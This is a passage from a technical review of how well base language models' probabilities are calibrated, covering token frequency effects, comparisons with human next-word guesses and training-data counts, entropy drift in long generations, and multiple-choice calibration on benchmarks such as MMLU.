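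The networks underestimated the probability of the new sequences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. More training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The missing probability went to ill-formed sequences rather than common ones. LeBrun and colleagues made ill-formed sequences by altering sequences from the language, and the networks overestimated their probability.

The underestimation is weak evidence of miscalibration. LeBrun and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the estimated probability minus that of the true one. Averaged over sequences from the true language, this error equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never positive. Every imperfect model must therefore underestimate on average by this measure, even if it is calibrated. The underestimation may also grow with rarity partly because longer sequences tend to be rarer and errors add up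 across tokens. An error of −0.1 per token becomes −3 over 30 tokens, which makes the estimate 20 times too low. The excess probability on ill-formed sequences is stronger evidence, because it shows that the networks put probability where the language has little.

It is unclear how far this applies to modern base models, which are trained on far more text. LeBrun and colleagues also trained their networks on the same small dataset several times. By about the fifth pass, the networks matched the true probabilities of training sequences almost perfectly but still underestimated those of new sequences. Such errors may matter more when a model generates long texts. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2's uncertainty rose sharply as it continued its own output.

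The clearest breakdown of calibration by token frequency comes from machine translation. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) divided tokens into the 3,000 most frequent, the next 9,000, and the rest. The most frequent tokens were the least likely to be miscalibrated. Rare tokens contributed more to both underestimation and overestimation, and underestimation was smaller with more training data. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences, so these results show only that token frequency can matter for calibration. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that base models were less well calibrated when two numbers in a text differed more in frequency.

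Few direct measurements of next-token calibration exist for current open base models, and no published work appears to break it down by both token frequency and domain. Such a breakdown would need only an open model and a collection of recent texts.

However, the test has to include all the positions where a token could have occurred but didn't, as well as those where it did. Suppose a token occurs at one position in a thousand and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 everywhere. The model is perfectly calibrated on this token. An evaluator who looked only at the positions where the token occurs would find a probability of 0.001 for something that happened every time, and would wrongly conclude that the model underestimates rare tokens.

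### Comparison with people's guesses

Almost every long context in a text is unique, so it has only one recorded continuation. Researchers can ask many people to guess the next word to learn what else could have followed. Ilia and Aziz used the Provo Corpus, in which an average of about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 passages. They drew 1,000 words per context from GPT-2 Small. To reduce computation, they drew 40 words from BLOOM for each of 669 contexts.

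They compared the shares of words using the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ_w | p(w) − q(w) |,

where p(w) is the share of people who gave the word w and q(w) is its share of the model's samples. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the people and the model have no word in common. As a baseline, Ilia and Aziz split the people into two groups and compared those.

| Compared with people's guesses | Average TVD |
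|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.64 |

Two groups of about 20 people differ a good deal by chance, which explains much of the 0.42. To gauge the rest, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with people's, and had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between groups of people. GPT-2 matched people worst where they disagreed with each other, and much better where the context left little choice, such as after a verb that requires a particular preposition. Grouping words by part of speech or by similar meaning gave similar results, so synonyms alone don't explain the mismatch.

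GPT-2 can have an ECE of 0.02 and still be far from people's guesses because calibration pools many contexts, while the distance compares distributions within each one. For example, a model might be unable to tell apart two equally common kinds of context, one in which 90% of people would continue with "dog" and 10% with "cat", and another in which these shares are reversed. If the model gives each word 50% in both, it is perfectly calibrated, because each word follows half the time. But its total variation distance from people is 0.40 in every context. To match the spread of people's continuations, a model must use everything in the context that people use, which calibration does not require.

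Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for language models and advise against using it. Their advice makes sense for anyone who wants a model to reproduce human variety. But their results do not show that GPT-2's probabilities are miscalibrated as forecasts of text, because a large distance between the model's distribution and the human one can come from a lack of information.

The comparison also assumes that people's guesses are a suitable target. A base model learns to predict what writers wrote, and readers who guess the next word may favour more obvious words than writers do. Ilia and Aziz found that people's guesses had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.14 against the actual words, well above GPT-2's 0.02. Part of this error comes from small samples, which tend to make the most popular guess look more popular than it is. Training GPT-2 further on some of the passages did not bring it closer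 to people, with an average distance of 0.66, so a mismatch in the type of text is a less likely explanation for the distance. A difference between writers and guessers could still explain it, because the further training also used text by writers.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026) report a similar result from a larger comparison in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They tested Pythia models on 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 human responses. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", while the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rated "swarm" highest. This model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people gave. Larger models ranked people's answers better, but the same shortfall appeared at every size. It remained when they renormalised the model's probabilities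 over the words people had given, except perhaps for the most popular words.

Jacobs and Grobol call this apparent miscalibration, but they grouped words by how many people gave them, and calibration requires grouping by the model's own probability. In the example with "dog" and "cat", the calibrated model gives 50% to a word that 90% of people choose, so it would look badly underconfident in their analysis. To test calibration, one would take all the words to which Pythia assigned 0.25 and check whether, on average, 25% of people gave them. Psychologists also invented the sentences, which are short and provide little context, so the result is weak evidence about longer, ordinary text.

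### Comparison with counts from the training data

Some short contexts recur millions of times in a large corpus, so one can count how often each token follows them and compare these proportions with the model's probabilities. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) makes this comparison for Pythia models and the Pile. If a context occurs 1,000 times and "of" follows 300 times, that token's empirical probability is 0.30. A model that reproduced these proportions exactly would have the lowest possible training loss.

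Izzo selected about 84,000 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens, deliberately including many common ones. For 20% of them, the model's distribution was almost identical to the counts, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056. Most of the closest matches were fixed patterns, such as templates and pieces of code, where the next token is nearly certain. Agreement generally improved with model size and training, but for some contexts the distance stayed close to 1.

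Many of these large distances do not indicate poor calibration. In the worst-fitting tenth of contexts, the median context occurred only twice in the Pile. If a context occurs once, the counts give 100% probability to the token that followed it. A model that matched these counts would have a lower training loss but would be severely overconfident on new text. Pythia instead spread its probability over many plausible tokens, as good calibration requires.

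The mismatches on frequent contexts are harder to dismiss, because thousands of occurrences give a fairly good estimate of the true distribution. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model's fit worsened as the continuations became more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between entropy and distance. The model was also too uncertain in the four examples that Izzo lists. For instance, the tag "<type>" occurs 18,562 times, and the counts of the tokens that follow it have an entropy of 3.86 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 47 equally likely tokens. The model's entropy was 6.88 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 970.

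Izzo tested some possible causes. The last layer of a language model has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, which limits the distributions the model can produce. This limit is probably not the main cause, because distributions fitted under it alone came much closer to the counts than the model's own did. Random differences between training runs mattered less as models grew.

A more likely explanation is that these contexts are short. Pythia's training windows have 2,048 tokens, and only about 1% of the predictions in each window have 20 tokens or fewer before them. Errors on short contexts therefore add little to the training loss, as Izzo suggests. Among the frequent contexts with varied continuations, the fit was better for longer ones, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. A base model may thus give worse probabilities after a few words than after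 a full page. Izzo's method cannot test this on unseen text, because it needs contexts that occur in the training data.

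## Do the probabilities stay calibrated when the model continues its own text?

The probabilities generally don't stay calibrated over long texts. As a base model continues its own output for hundreds of tokens, its next-token distributions become more spread out than they are on human text, and the output may end in nonsense. For prose, this happens almost as much in larger models as in smaller ones. The usual remedies make the distributions less spread out, but they also make the model worse at predicting what people write.

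In training and in tests on human text, the model always continues a passage that a person wrote. But when it generates text, its context fills with its own tokens. A single odd word makes the context slightly unlike the training text, which makes another odd word more likely. Tests on human text cannot detect this problem because they never include such contexts.

### Entropy calibration

Text that a model invents has no true next token to check a prediction against. Researchers therefore compare the model's average uncertainty on its own text with its average loss on human text. With logarithms in nats, these are

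H_t = average of −ln p(ŷ_t | ŷ_1 … ŷ_{t−1}) over texts ŷ that the model generates,

L_t = average of −ln p(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}) over texts y that people wrote.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if its entropy per step (H_t) and log loss per step (L_t) have equal sums over all steps. Braverman and colleagues introduced the idea.

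Suppose a model gives 80% to one token and 20% to another. Its entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats. Its log loss depends on how often people use the first token.

| People use the first token | Entropy | Log loss | The model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.50 | 0.78 | overconfident |
| 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | calibrated |
| 95% of the time | 0.50 | 0.29 | underconfident |

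Entropy calibration is a weak requirement because overconfidence in some contexts can cancel underconfidence in others, as it can when average confidence is compared with overall accuracy. Large mismatches are still easy to see in the text. Cao and colleagues show excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Those with an entropy below 1 nat per token were repetitive or copied from real articles, those near 2.5 nats read like normal prose, and one at 7.6 nats was a string of random characters.

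### The upward drift

Braverman and colleagues measured the drift in two LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and two transformers, the design behind current language models. They started each model on a piece of human text, let it generate at least 500 continuations, and measured its entropy at the 700th word. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of log loss or entropy. It is the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty.

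| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | Increase in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 predicted human text best and drifted most. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's data, so Braverman and colleagues used New York Times articles. GPT-2's loss on these articles was close to the published figure. In their plots, entropy starts near the log loss and rises with each generated word, so the drift should matter little for an answer of one letter or a few words.

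### How a tiny error grows

Braverman and colleagues also asked how large the drift could be in theory. Let ε be a model's excess log loss per token, the amount by which its loss exceeds the entropy of human text. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of M tokens, they prove that the gap between entropy and log loss is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) · (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T).

They first mix in a very small share of random text so no probability is extremely close to zero. Cao and colleagues summarise the bound as a possible deviation of ε + √(εt) at step t, which leaves out the factor for vocabulary size.

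This guarantee is very weak. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, ε would have to be about 0.000005 nats to guarantee a gap below 1.1 nats. At ε = 0.001, the bound is above ln M, the highest possible entropy, so it doesn't exclude any possible gap.

An example from Braverman and colleagues shows why the bound can't be much better. Suppose a model writes exactly like people, except that at each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. On human text, this flaw raises its loss by at most about 0.001 nats per word, because it reserves only 0.1% of its probability for the switch. But when the model continues its own text, 63% of its texts have turned into noise after 1,000 words. A difference of 0.001 nats is about as small as the reduction in loss from recalibrating Pythia on human text, so a model can look almost perfect on that test and still often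 fail to write long, coherent texts.

### A correction to whole texts

In principle, one adjustment removes the mismatch without raising the log loss. It applies a temperature τ to the probability of the whole text instead of each token:

p_τ(text) = p(text)^(1/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(text)^(1/τ) over all possible texts. The evaluator picks the τ with the lowest log loss on human text. Write b for 1/τ, A for the average of −ln p over human texts, and B for its average over texts drawn from the adjusted model. The adjusted model's log loss is bA + ln Z and its entropy is bB + ln Z. The derivative of the log loss with respect to b is A − B, which is zero at the minimum, so the log loss and the entropy are equal there. The log loss cannot be higher than before, because τ = 1 was one of the choices.

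The obstacle is computing Z, which has more than 10^4,000 terms for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens. Lowering the temperature of each token separately is easy but gives a different result. Suppose the only possible texts are "ab" with probability 0.40, "ba" with 0.30 and "bb" with 0.30. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token lowers the chance of starting with "a" from 0.40 to 0.31, because "b" is the more likely first token. Applying it to whole texts raises that chance to 0.47, because "ab" is the most likely text. The whole-text method favours tokens that lead to predictable continuations, so it has to account for every possible continuation.

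Finding the right correction for the whole text at each token requires knowing how uncertain the model will be hundreds of tokens later, which is hard to compute. Training should remove errors that are easy to correct, so this difficulty may explain why the drift remains.

Braverman and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation because it looks only one word ahead. It lowers the probability of words that would leave the model more uncertain about the next word, and a single parameter, fitted to human text, controls how strongly. This cut the perplexity of an LSTM's generated text by almost 20 points, a little over half the gap in the table.

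Researchers can now sample approximately from the whole-text distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, repeatedly cut a text at a random point, regenerate the rest, and accept or reject the new version according to the relative probabilities of the two. This uses only ratios of probabilities, so Z cancels. They wanted to improve answers to reasoning problems, and they report gains close to those from reinforcement learning. Their results don't test calibration, because they did not choose the temperature to match entropy to log loss. Too low a temperature may also overcorrect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base with a whole-text temperature of 0.25 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy on 90 older problems stayed at 10%, and the share of responses ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

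### Larger models drift almost as much

GPT-2 is small by current standards, so larger models might not have this problem. Cao and colleagues tested this on 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories from an online forum (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). There were 5,000 examples per dataset, each with 128 tokens of human text to start from, and the models generated up to 1,024 tokens without truncation or a change of temperature.

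Log loss on human text stayed constant or fell slightly from one token to the next, but entropy rose on the models' own text. For articles and stories, entropy rose at similar rates across model sizes, while for code it rose more slowly in larger models.

Cao and colleagues measured calibration error as the difference between average entropy and average log loss, and plotted it against model size on logarithmic scales. The points for each model family lay close to a straight line, so the error is roughly proportional to a power of model size. With an exponent of −0.10, a model ten times larger has 10^(−0.10) = 0.79 times the error, and cutting the error to a tenth would take a model ten billion times larger. With an exponent of −0.35, a model about 720 times larger would be enough.

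| Dataset | Exponent, Llama 2 and Pythia | Exponent, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.089 |
| WritingPrompts | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| CodeContests | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers finished base training on cleaner and less varied text. They could not check this, because only Pythia's developers have published the details of their training. The measured errors may also be slightly off, because the team generated text with the full models but computed probabilities with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

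### The explanation from rare tokens

The predicted exponents come from a deliberately simple model of how generation goes wrong. In it, a program counts the tokens in a training text of m tokens and then generates by drawing from those counts. If it ever draws a token that it saw only once in training, it "derails", and its entropy is higher by a constant C from then on. The chance q of drawing such a token is the singleton rate from the theorems about hallucination, counted over tokens instead of facts. As long as few texts have derailed, the average entropy at step t is about

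H_t ≈ H_0 + q·t·C.

For example, if q = 0.0005 and C = 3.5 nats, 18% of texts have derailed after 400 tokens, and average entropy has risen by 0.63 nats.

How fast q falls with more training text depends on how common rare words are. In many languages, the i-th most frequent word has a probability roughly proportional to 1/i^α, a pattern called a power law. For large m, q is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1). If α is 1.5, a thousand times more text reduces q to a tenth. If α is close to 1, q hardly falls at all, because more text keeps adding words that occur only once. Cao and colleagues estimated α as 0.918 for WikiText, 1.114 for WritingPrompts and 1.5 for CodeContests. The predictions in the table use these values. Cao and colleagues also suggest that rare ideas in a text behave like rare words.

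The account correctly predicts that code improves faster than prose, but this is the only real contrast among the three datasets, and code differs from prose in many other ways. Cao and colleagues call for tests on more datasets. They also estimated α from the 5,000 most frequent tokens, whereas the theory concerns the rarest. For WikiText the formula does not strictly apply, because with α below 1 the probabilities of an infinite vocabulary cannot add up to one. Finally, the theory is about the amount of training text, but the experiment varied model size. Since all the Pythia models were trained on the same text, the theory by itself predicts no improvement from smaller to larger ones.

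The explanation also doesn't account for why the measured log loss does not rise on human text. People use rare words too, and in the simple model these should also worsen the predictions that follow and raise the log loss. Real models evidently still predict well after rare words that people chose, perhaps because those words make sense in context. The damage would then come from rare words that don't fit, which the simple model doesn't distinguish from the others.

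### What sharper sampling costs

People rarely sample from a model's unmodified distribution. They lower the temperature, keep only the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling), or keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share such as 0.9 (top-p sampling). These methods make unlikely tokens rarer or remove them.

Sharpening the probabilities raises log loss on human text, which Cao and colleagues treat as a loss of diversity, since the model covers less of what people write. Suppose the model that gives 80% and 20% to two tokens is right about both. At a temperature of 0.8, the probabilities become 85% and 15%. Entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.42 nats, but log loss rises from 0.500 to 0.509. If a model's token probabilities are already calibrated on human text, sharpening them makes them overconfident on that text. Top-k and top-p sampling can raise log loss much more,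 because a single human token outside the permitted set makes it infinite.

Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, and each reduction lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature at which the two matched was similar for small and large models, which fits the finding that size makes little difference. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and it left the entropy of the largest models below their log loss. In Llama 3, unlike the other models, tuning seemed to increase calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect a technical fault in how they ran the Llama 3 models, so the evidence on tuning comes mainly from Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

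*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that entropy per step usually falls as Llama models, including the base models, generate text. This is compatible with the upward drift because the paper used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens at every step. If unlikely tokens cause the drift, discarding them should prevent it. Nobody appears to have confirmed this by sampling from the same prompts with and without this cutoff.

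Cao and colleagues also prove that the trade-off between entropy and log loss is not inevitable. Their procedure approximates the whole-text temperature by changing each token's probability to

p′(y_t) ∝ p(y_t)^(1 + a_t) · exp(−a_t · F(y_t)),

where F(y_t) is a prediction of the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model picks y_t, and a_t is a strength fitted to human text at each step. If the predictions of F are off by δ on average and the fitting is nearly exact, the calibration error is at most about 2δ per step, and log loss is no higher than before.

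The proof assumes that someone can train accurate predictors of F, which is demanding. At 2.5 nats per token, the remaining entropy of a 1,000-token text is about 2,500 nats, and a guarantee of 0.1 nats per step requires predicting it to within 0.05 nats. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, or 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and a 50,000-token vocabulary. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and did not run it. They suggest that cruder predictions of future entropy, such as predictions that cover only the next few tokens, might achieve part of the benefit.

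## Are base models calibrated on multiple-choice questions?

Large base models are often close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt labels the options with letters and the answer is a single letter. The first researchers to test this, in 2020, concluded the opposite. The question format explains part of the difference, but the models and the way researchers judged them also differed.

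### Early tests found poor calibration

The most common test is MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected its 15,908 questions from freely available sources such as practice exams and used them to test GPT-3, a family of base models from OpenAI. Their prompt named the subject, gave the question with options marked (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer:". They took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered 43.9% correctly. The three smaller models did about as well as random guessing.

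Hendrycks and colleagues then compared the largest model's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy there. Without solved examples, the difference reached 24 percentage points, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects was 0.63. With examples, the difference reached 14 points, and the correlation was 0.81. The model also gave some wrong answers with high confidence. For example, it put 97.5% on human somatic cells containing 23 chromosomes, which is the number of pairs. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated.

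This conclusion is better supported for the prompts without examples. MMLU's test set has at least 100 questions per subject and about 250 on average. At an accuracy of 44%, the accuracy measured on 100 questions typically differs from the true accuracy by about 5 points, and the largest of 57 such differences would be around 12 points, or around 8 with 250 questions per subject. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore show a largest gap of 8 to 12 points, not far below 14, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 24 points. However, some errors may also have cancelled within the averages.

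*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three other models and found them poorly calibrated too. Only GPT-2 is a base model in the strict sense. The other two, T5 and BART, learned to restore missing or damaged parts of a text rather than to predict the next token. The prompts listed the options with letters, but Jiang and colleagues computed the probability of each option's full text rather than of its letter, then renormalised over the options.

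They used MMLU and a mixture of other datasets, including science exams, reading comprehension and questions about social situations. They calculated ECE over all the answer options, not just the most probable one.

| Model | Accuracy, mixed datasets | ECE, mixed datasets | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 31.3% | 0.231 | 26.8% | 0.248 |
| T5, 11 billion | 35.9% | 0.206 | 27.4% | 0.235 |
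| BART, 0.4 billion | 29.5% | 0.225 | | |
| GPT-2 large, 0.7 billion | 27.2% | 0.244 | | |

On MMLU, T5 was barely more accurate than random guessing, which gets 25% right. Most of its probabilities were near 0 or 1, though a model with that accuracy could be calibrated by giving each option about 25%. The smaller T5 had an ECE of 0.248, about two thirds of the 0.37 that a model with 26.8% accuracy would have by this measure if it always gave 100% to one option.

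### A promising result for Gopher

Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, was the first large base model to show encouraging calibration on MMLU. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) prompted it with five solved examples and lettered options, then compared the probabilities of the labels "(A)" to "(D)". Gopher answered 60.0% of the questions correctly. The paper plots its calibration with one point for each subject and describes it as good, but doesn't give an ECE.

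This setup is close to the one Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-3, with the same questions, lettered options and number of examples. The most obvious difference is the model, which was larger and more accurate.

Gopher may have seen some of the questions before. Its developers removed training documents that resembled certain test sets, but not MMLU. A model that has memorised a question and its answer will be both confident and correct, so it looks calibrated, but we learn little about its calibration on unfamiliar questions. The problem may be small, since Hendrycks and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3 had memorised MMLU questions, and most of the questions come from documents that print the answers on separate pages.

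### The tests by Kadavath and colleagues

Gopher's result led Kadavath and colleagues to try several multiple-choice formats on a much wider range of questions. They used four of Anthropic's own base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each had trained on 850 billion tokens, about 10% of them code. Their main prompt had this form:

```
Question: [the question]
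Choices:
 (A) [first option]
 (B) [second option]
 (C) [third option]
Answer:
```

Kadavath and colleagues used the model's probability for each option's label as its probability for that option. When the prompt included solved examples, they drew the examples at random from the same test. For MMLU they ignored subject boundaries, so a law question could follow examples from biology.

They used five sources of questions:

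- BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, from which they took all the multiple-choice tasks
- MMLU
- TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions
- QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages
- LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning

Their reliability diagrams pool the probabilities of all options, with an equal number in each of ten bins.

The curve for the largest model was close to the diagonal on BIG-bench as a whole. Large models were also well calibrated on the other four tests, including LogiQA, which was difficult for them, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers. Calibration was typically good even without solved examples, but it improved with examples and with model size. Kadavath and colleagues present these results as graphs and don't state ECE values in the text.

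The diagrams give little detail at high confidence. A four-option question contributes four probabilities, at most one of which can be above 50%. With ten bins of equal count, each bin holds 0.4 probabilities per question. If the model gives more than 80% to its answer on 40% of the questions, those answers fill the top bin and become a single point, so the diagram can't show whether answers at 99% are right more often than answers at 80%. Most of the other points describe options that the model rates as unlikely. A curve close to the diagonal therefore shows that the model is good at ruling options out, but is weaker evidence about its most confident answers.

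Pooling also hides differences between BIG-bench tasks. Kadavath and colleagues show separate curves for some large tasks on which calibration was fairly bad.

### Accuracy and calibration across tasks

Are the models calibrated only on tasks that they find easy? To check, Kadavath and colleagues plotted the ECE of each BIG-bench task against its accuracy. Tasks have different numbers of options, so they rescaled accuracy to make random guessing 0 and a perfect score 1:

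normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

On a four-option task, for example, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes a normalised accuracy of (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5. They found no noticeable correlation between normalised accuracy and ECE.

We would expect this result if calibration doesn't depend on accuracy, since a calibrated model spreads its probability more evenly over the options when a task is harder. The result is also hard to explain by high accuracy alone. A model that gave nearly 100% to its chosen answer on every question would have an ECE close to its error rate, so it would look much better calibrated on easy tasks.

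The lack of correlation doesn't mean that every task had a low ECE. Some tasks have few questions, so chance makes their measured ECE higher and less reliable, which could obscure a weak relationship.

### Why the format should matter

Kadavath and colleagues credit the visible options and the short labels for the model's calibration. The options keep the model from dividing its probability among different wordings of the same answer, and the labels let it give its whole answer in one token.

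Without labels, an evaluator has to compare strings of different lengths and wordings. Suppose a model treats two options as equally likely to be right. The first is a single token with a probability of 0.50. The second has five tokens, with a probability of 0.50 for the first and 0.80 for each of the other four, because some probability goes to other wordings. The second string then has a probability of 0.50 × 0.80⁴ = 0.20. After renormalising, the first option gets 71% rather than 50%.

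Longer strings can also make a model look far too certain. Suppose two options have ten tokens each, with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.50 per token in one and 0.40 in the other. The first string is 1.25¹⁰ = 9.3 times as probable as the second, so it gets 90% of the probability after renormalising. A small difference per token, perhaps due only to more familiar wording, becomes high confidence. This probably contributed to the extreme probabilities reported for T5, BART and GPT-2. In one example of the effect of wording, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option "devoted" with "dedicated", and its probability rose from 0.04 to 0.94.

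Listing the options in the prompt should reduce this problem, because the model can copy the text. Once it has produced the first token or two of an option, the rest should be nearly certain. But small models may not reliably copy the options exactly, whereas answering with a letter avoids the problem altogether.

Lettered answers also make miscalibration easier for training to correct, according to the argument from local loss optimality. Exams that use them are common on the web, so pretraining probably includes many chances to make these corrections.

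### How much of the reversal does the format explain?

The most direct evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who compared two formats on the same BIG-bench tasks. One labels each option with a letter. The other, BIG-bench's default, puts the word "choice:" before each option and requires the model to write out the full answer. Calibration was poorer in the default format. Since the models and questions were the same, the format must have caused the difference.

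However, the default format lists the options too, as does every variation in this comparison. The comparison therefore supports using letters and single-token answers, but it doesn't test whether the options need to be visible. Kadavath and colleagues call visibility crucial, and their argument about different wordings is convincing, but it remains untested here. Another variation, which replaced one option with "none of the above", made calibration worse even though the options had letters.

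The prompts in both early studies listed the options, so whether the models could see them can't explain why the early results were worse. Jiang and colleagues used full answer texts, which could explain part of the poor calibration they found, but a model can still have a low ECE with this method. In the same study, the 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, a T5 model with further training on question answering, had an ECE of 0.067 and an accuracy of 81.6% on the mixed datasets. On MMLU, its ECE was 0.175 and its accuracy was 47.9%. T5, BART and GPT-2 had no such training and were small by later standards, so they may have been unable to use the list of options in any format.

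The GPT-3 results need a different explanation, because Hendrycks and colleagues already showed the model the answer options and had it answer with a single letter. Model size alone can't explain the difference either, since GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters as the largest model Kadavath and colleagues tested. Differences in training may have mattered, but the studies differed in too many other ways to isolate their effect.

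Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers judged calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasised the subjects with the largest gaps, whereas Kadavath and colleagues mainly looked at whole tests. Some of GPT-3's errors might have cancelled out in a diagram that pooled the subjects. Gopher's graph is more useful for comparison because it separates them.

### Measurements on newer open models

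Anthropic has not released the models in these tests, so other researchers can't repeat the measurements on them, but they can test open base models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Their prompt introduced a multiple-choice question, listed its four options with letters and ended with "Answer:", without any solved examples. They measured calibration using ten bins of equal width.

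| Base model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 |

These errors are small and support the earlier finding that large base models can be calibrated without solved examples. Gemma 3 27B has the largest error, with probabilities off by about 10 percentage points on average.

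The paper describes an ECE that pools all four options, but the published values fit a calculation that uses only the top answer. The clearest evidence is the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, which has an accuracy of 58.1% and a Brier score of 0.416 in the chat format. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over all four options cannot exceed 0.36. A Brier score for the top answers alone would be 0.419 if the model gave each of them 100%, which is very close to the published value. The base models' values probably come from the same calculation, which would make them closer to the ECE that Kadavath and colleagues used, though the bins differ.

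If Qwen3 30B had given the same answers with 100% confidence, its ECE would have been 0.19. For Gemma 3 4B, it would have been 0.51. Gemma's ECE of 0.062 is therefore at least as impressive as Qwen's 0.040, because Qwen was more accurate and so had less room to be overconfident.

These results probably come from the 285 questions in MMLU's development set, five for each subject, rather than from the 14,079 test questions, and so small a sample limits what we can conclude from them. All six base accuracies are multiples of 1/285, to the precision given. For example, the published accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B are 62.81% (179/285) and 49.47% (141/285).

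With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance. The two Qwen models are indistinguishable from perfect calibration, and only Gemma 3 27B is clearly above this range. But a true error of a few points could go unnoticed. On the full test set, chance would contribute less than 0.01 to the measured ECE. The development questions are also an unusual sample, because evaluators often use them as solved examples in prompts. Published copies of those prompts may have put the questions and their answers into the models' training text.

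*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reported a very different result after evaluating 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a short request. This task also has a fixed set of answers, but the paper approximated confidence from free text instead of using the probabilities of option letters, and it gave the models no solved examples.

| Base model | ECE on intent classification |
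|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 |

The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B was thus about six times as high as on MMLU. Chance variation in a sample of 285 questions can't explain such a large difference. The two studies differed in both task and confidence measure, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed. Without examples, a base model may also fail to recognise that it should reply with a label from the list, and a free-text measure can't separate this failure from uncertainty about the label. Testing the same requests with lettered options would show whether Llama's probabilities are poorly calibrated on this task or the free-text measure is a poor guide to them.

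## Can a base model judge whether an answer is correct?

A large base model can judge a proposed answer fairly well if the prompt includes examples of answers from the same task labeled correct or incorrect. Without those examples, its judgments of its own answers are poorly calibrated, and smaller open models often do little better than guessing.

### True-or-false questions

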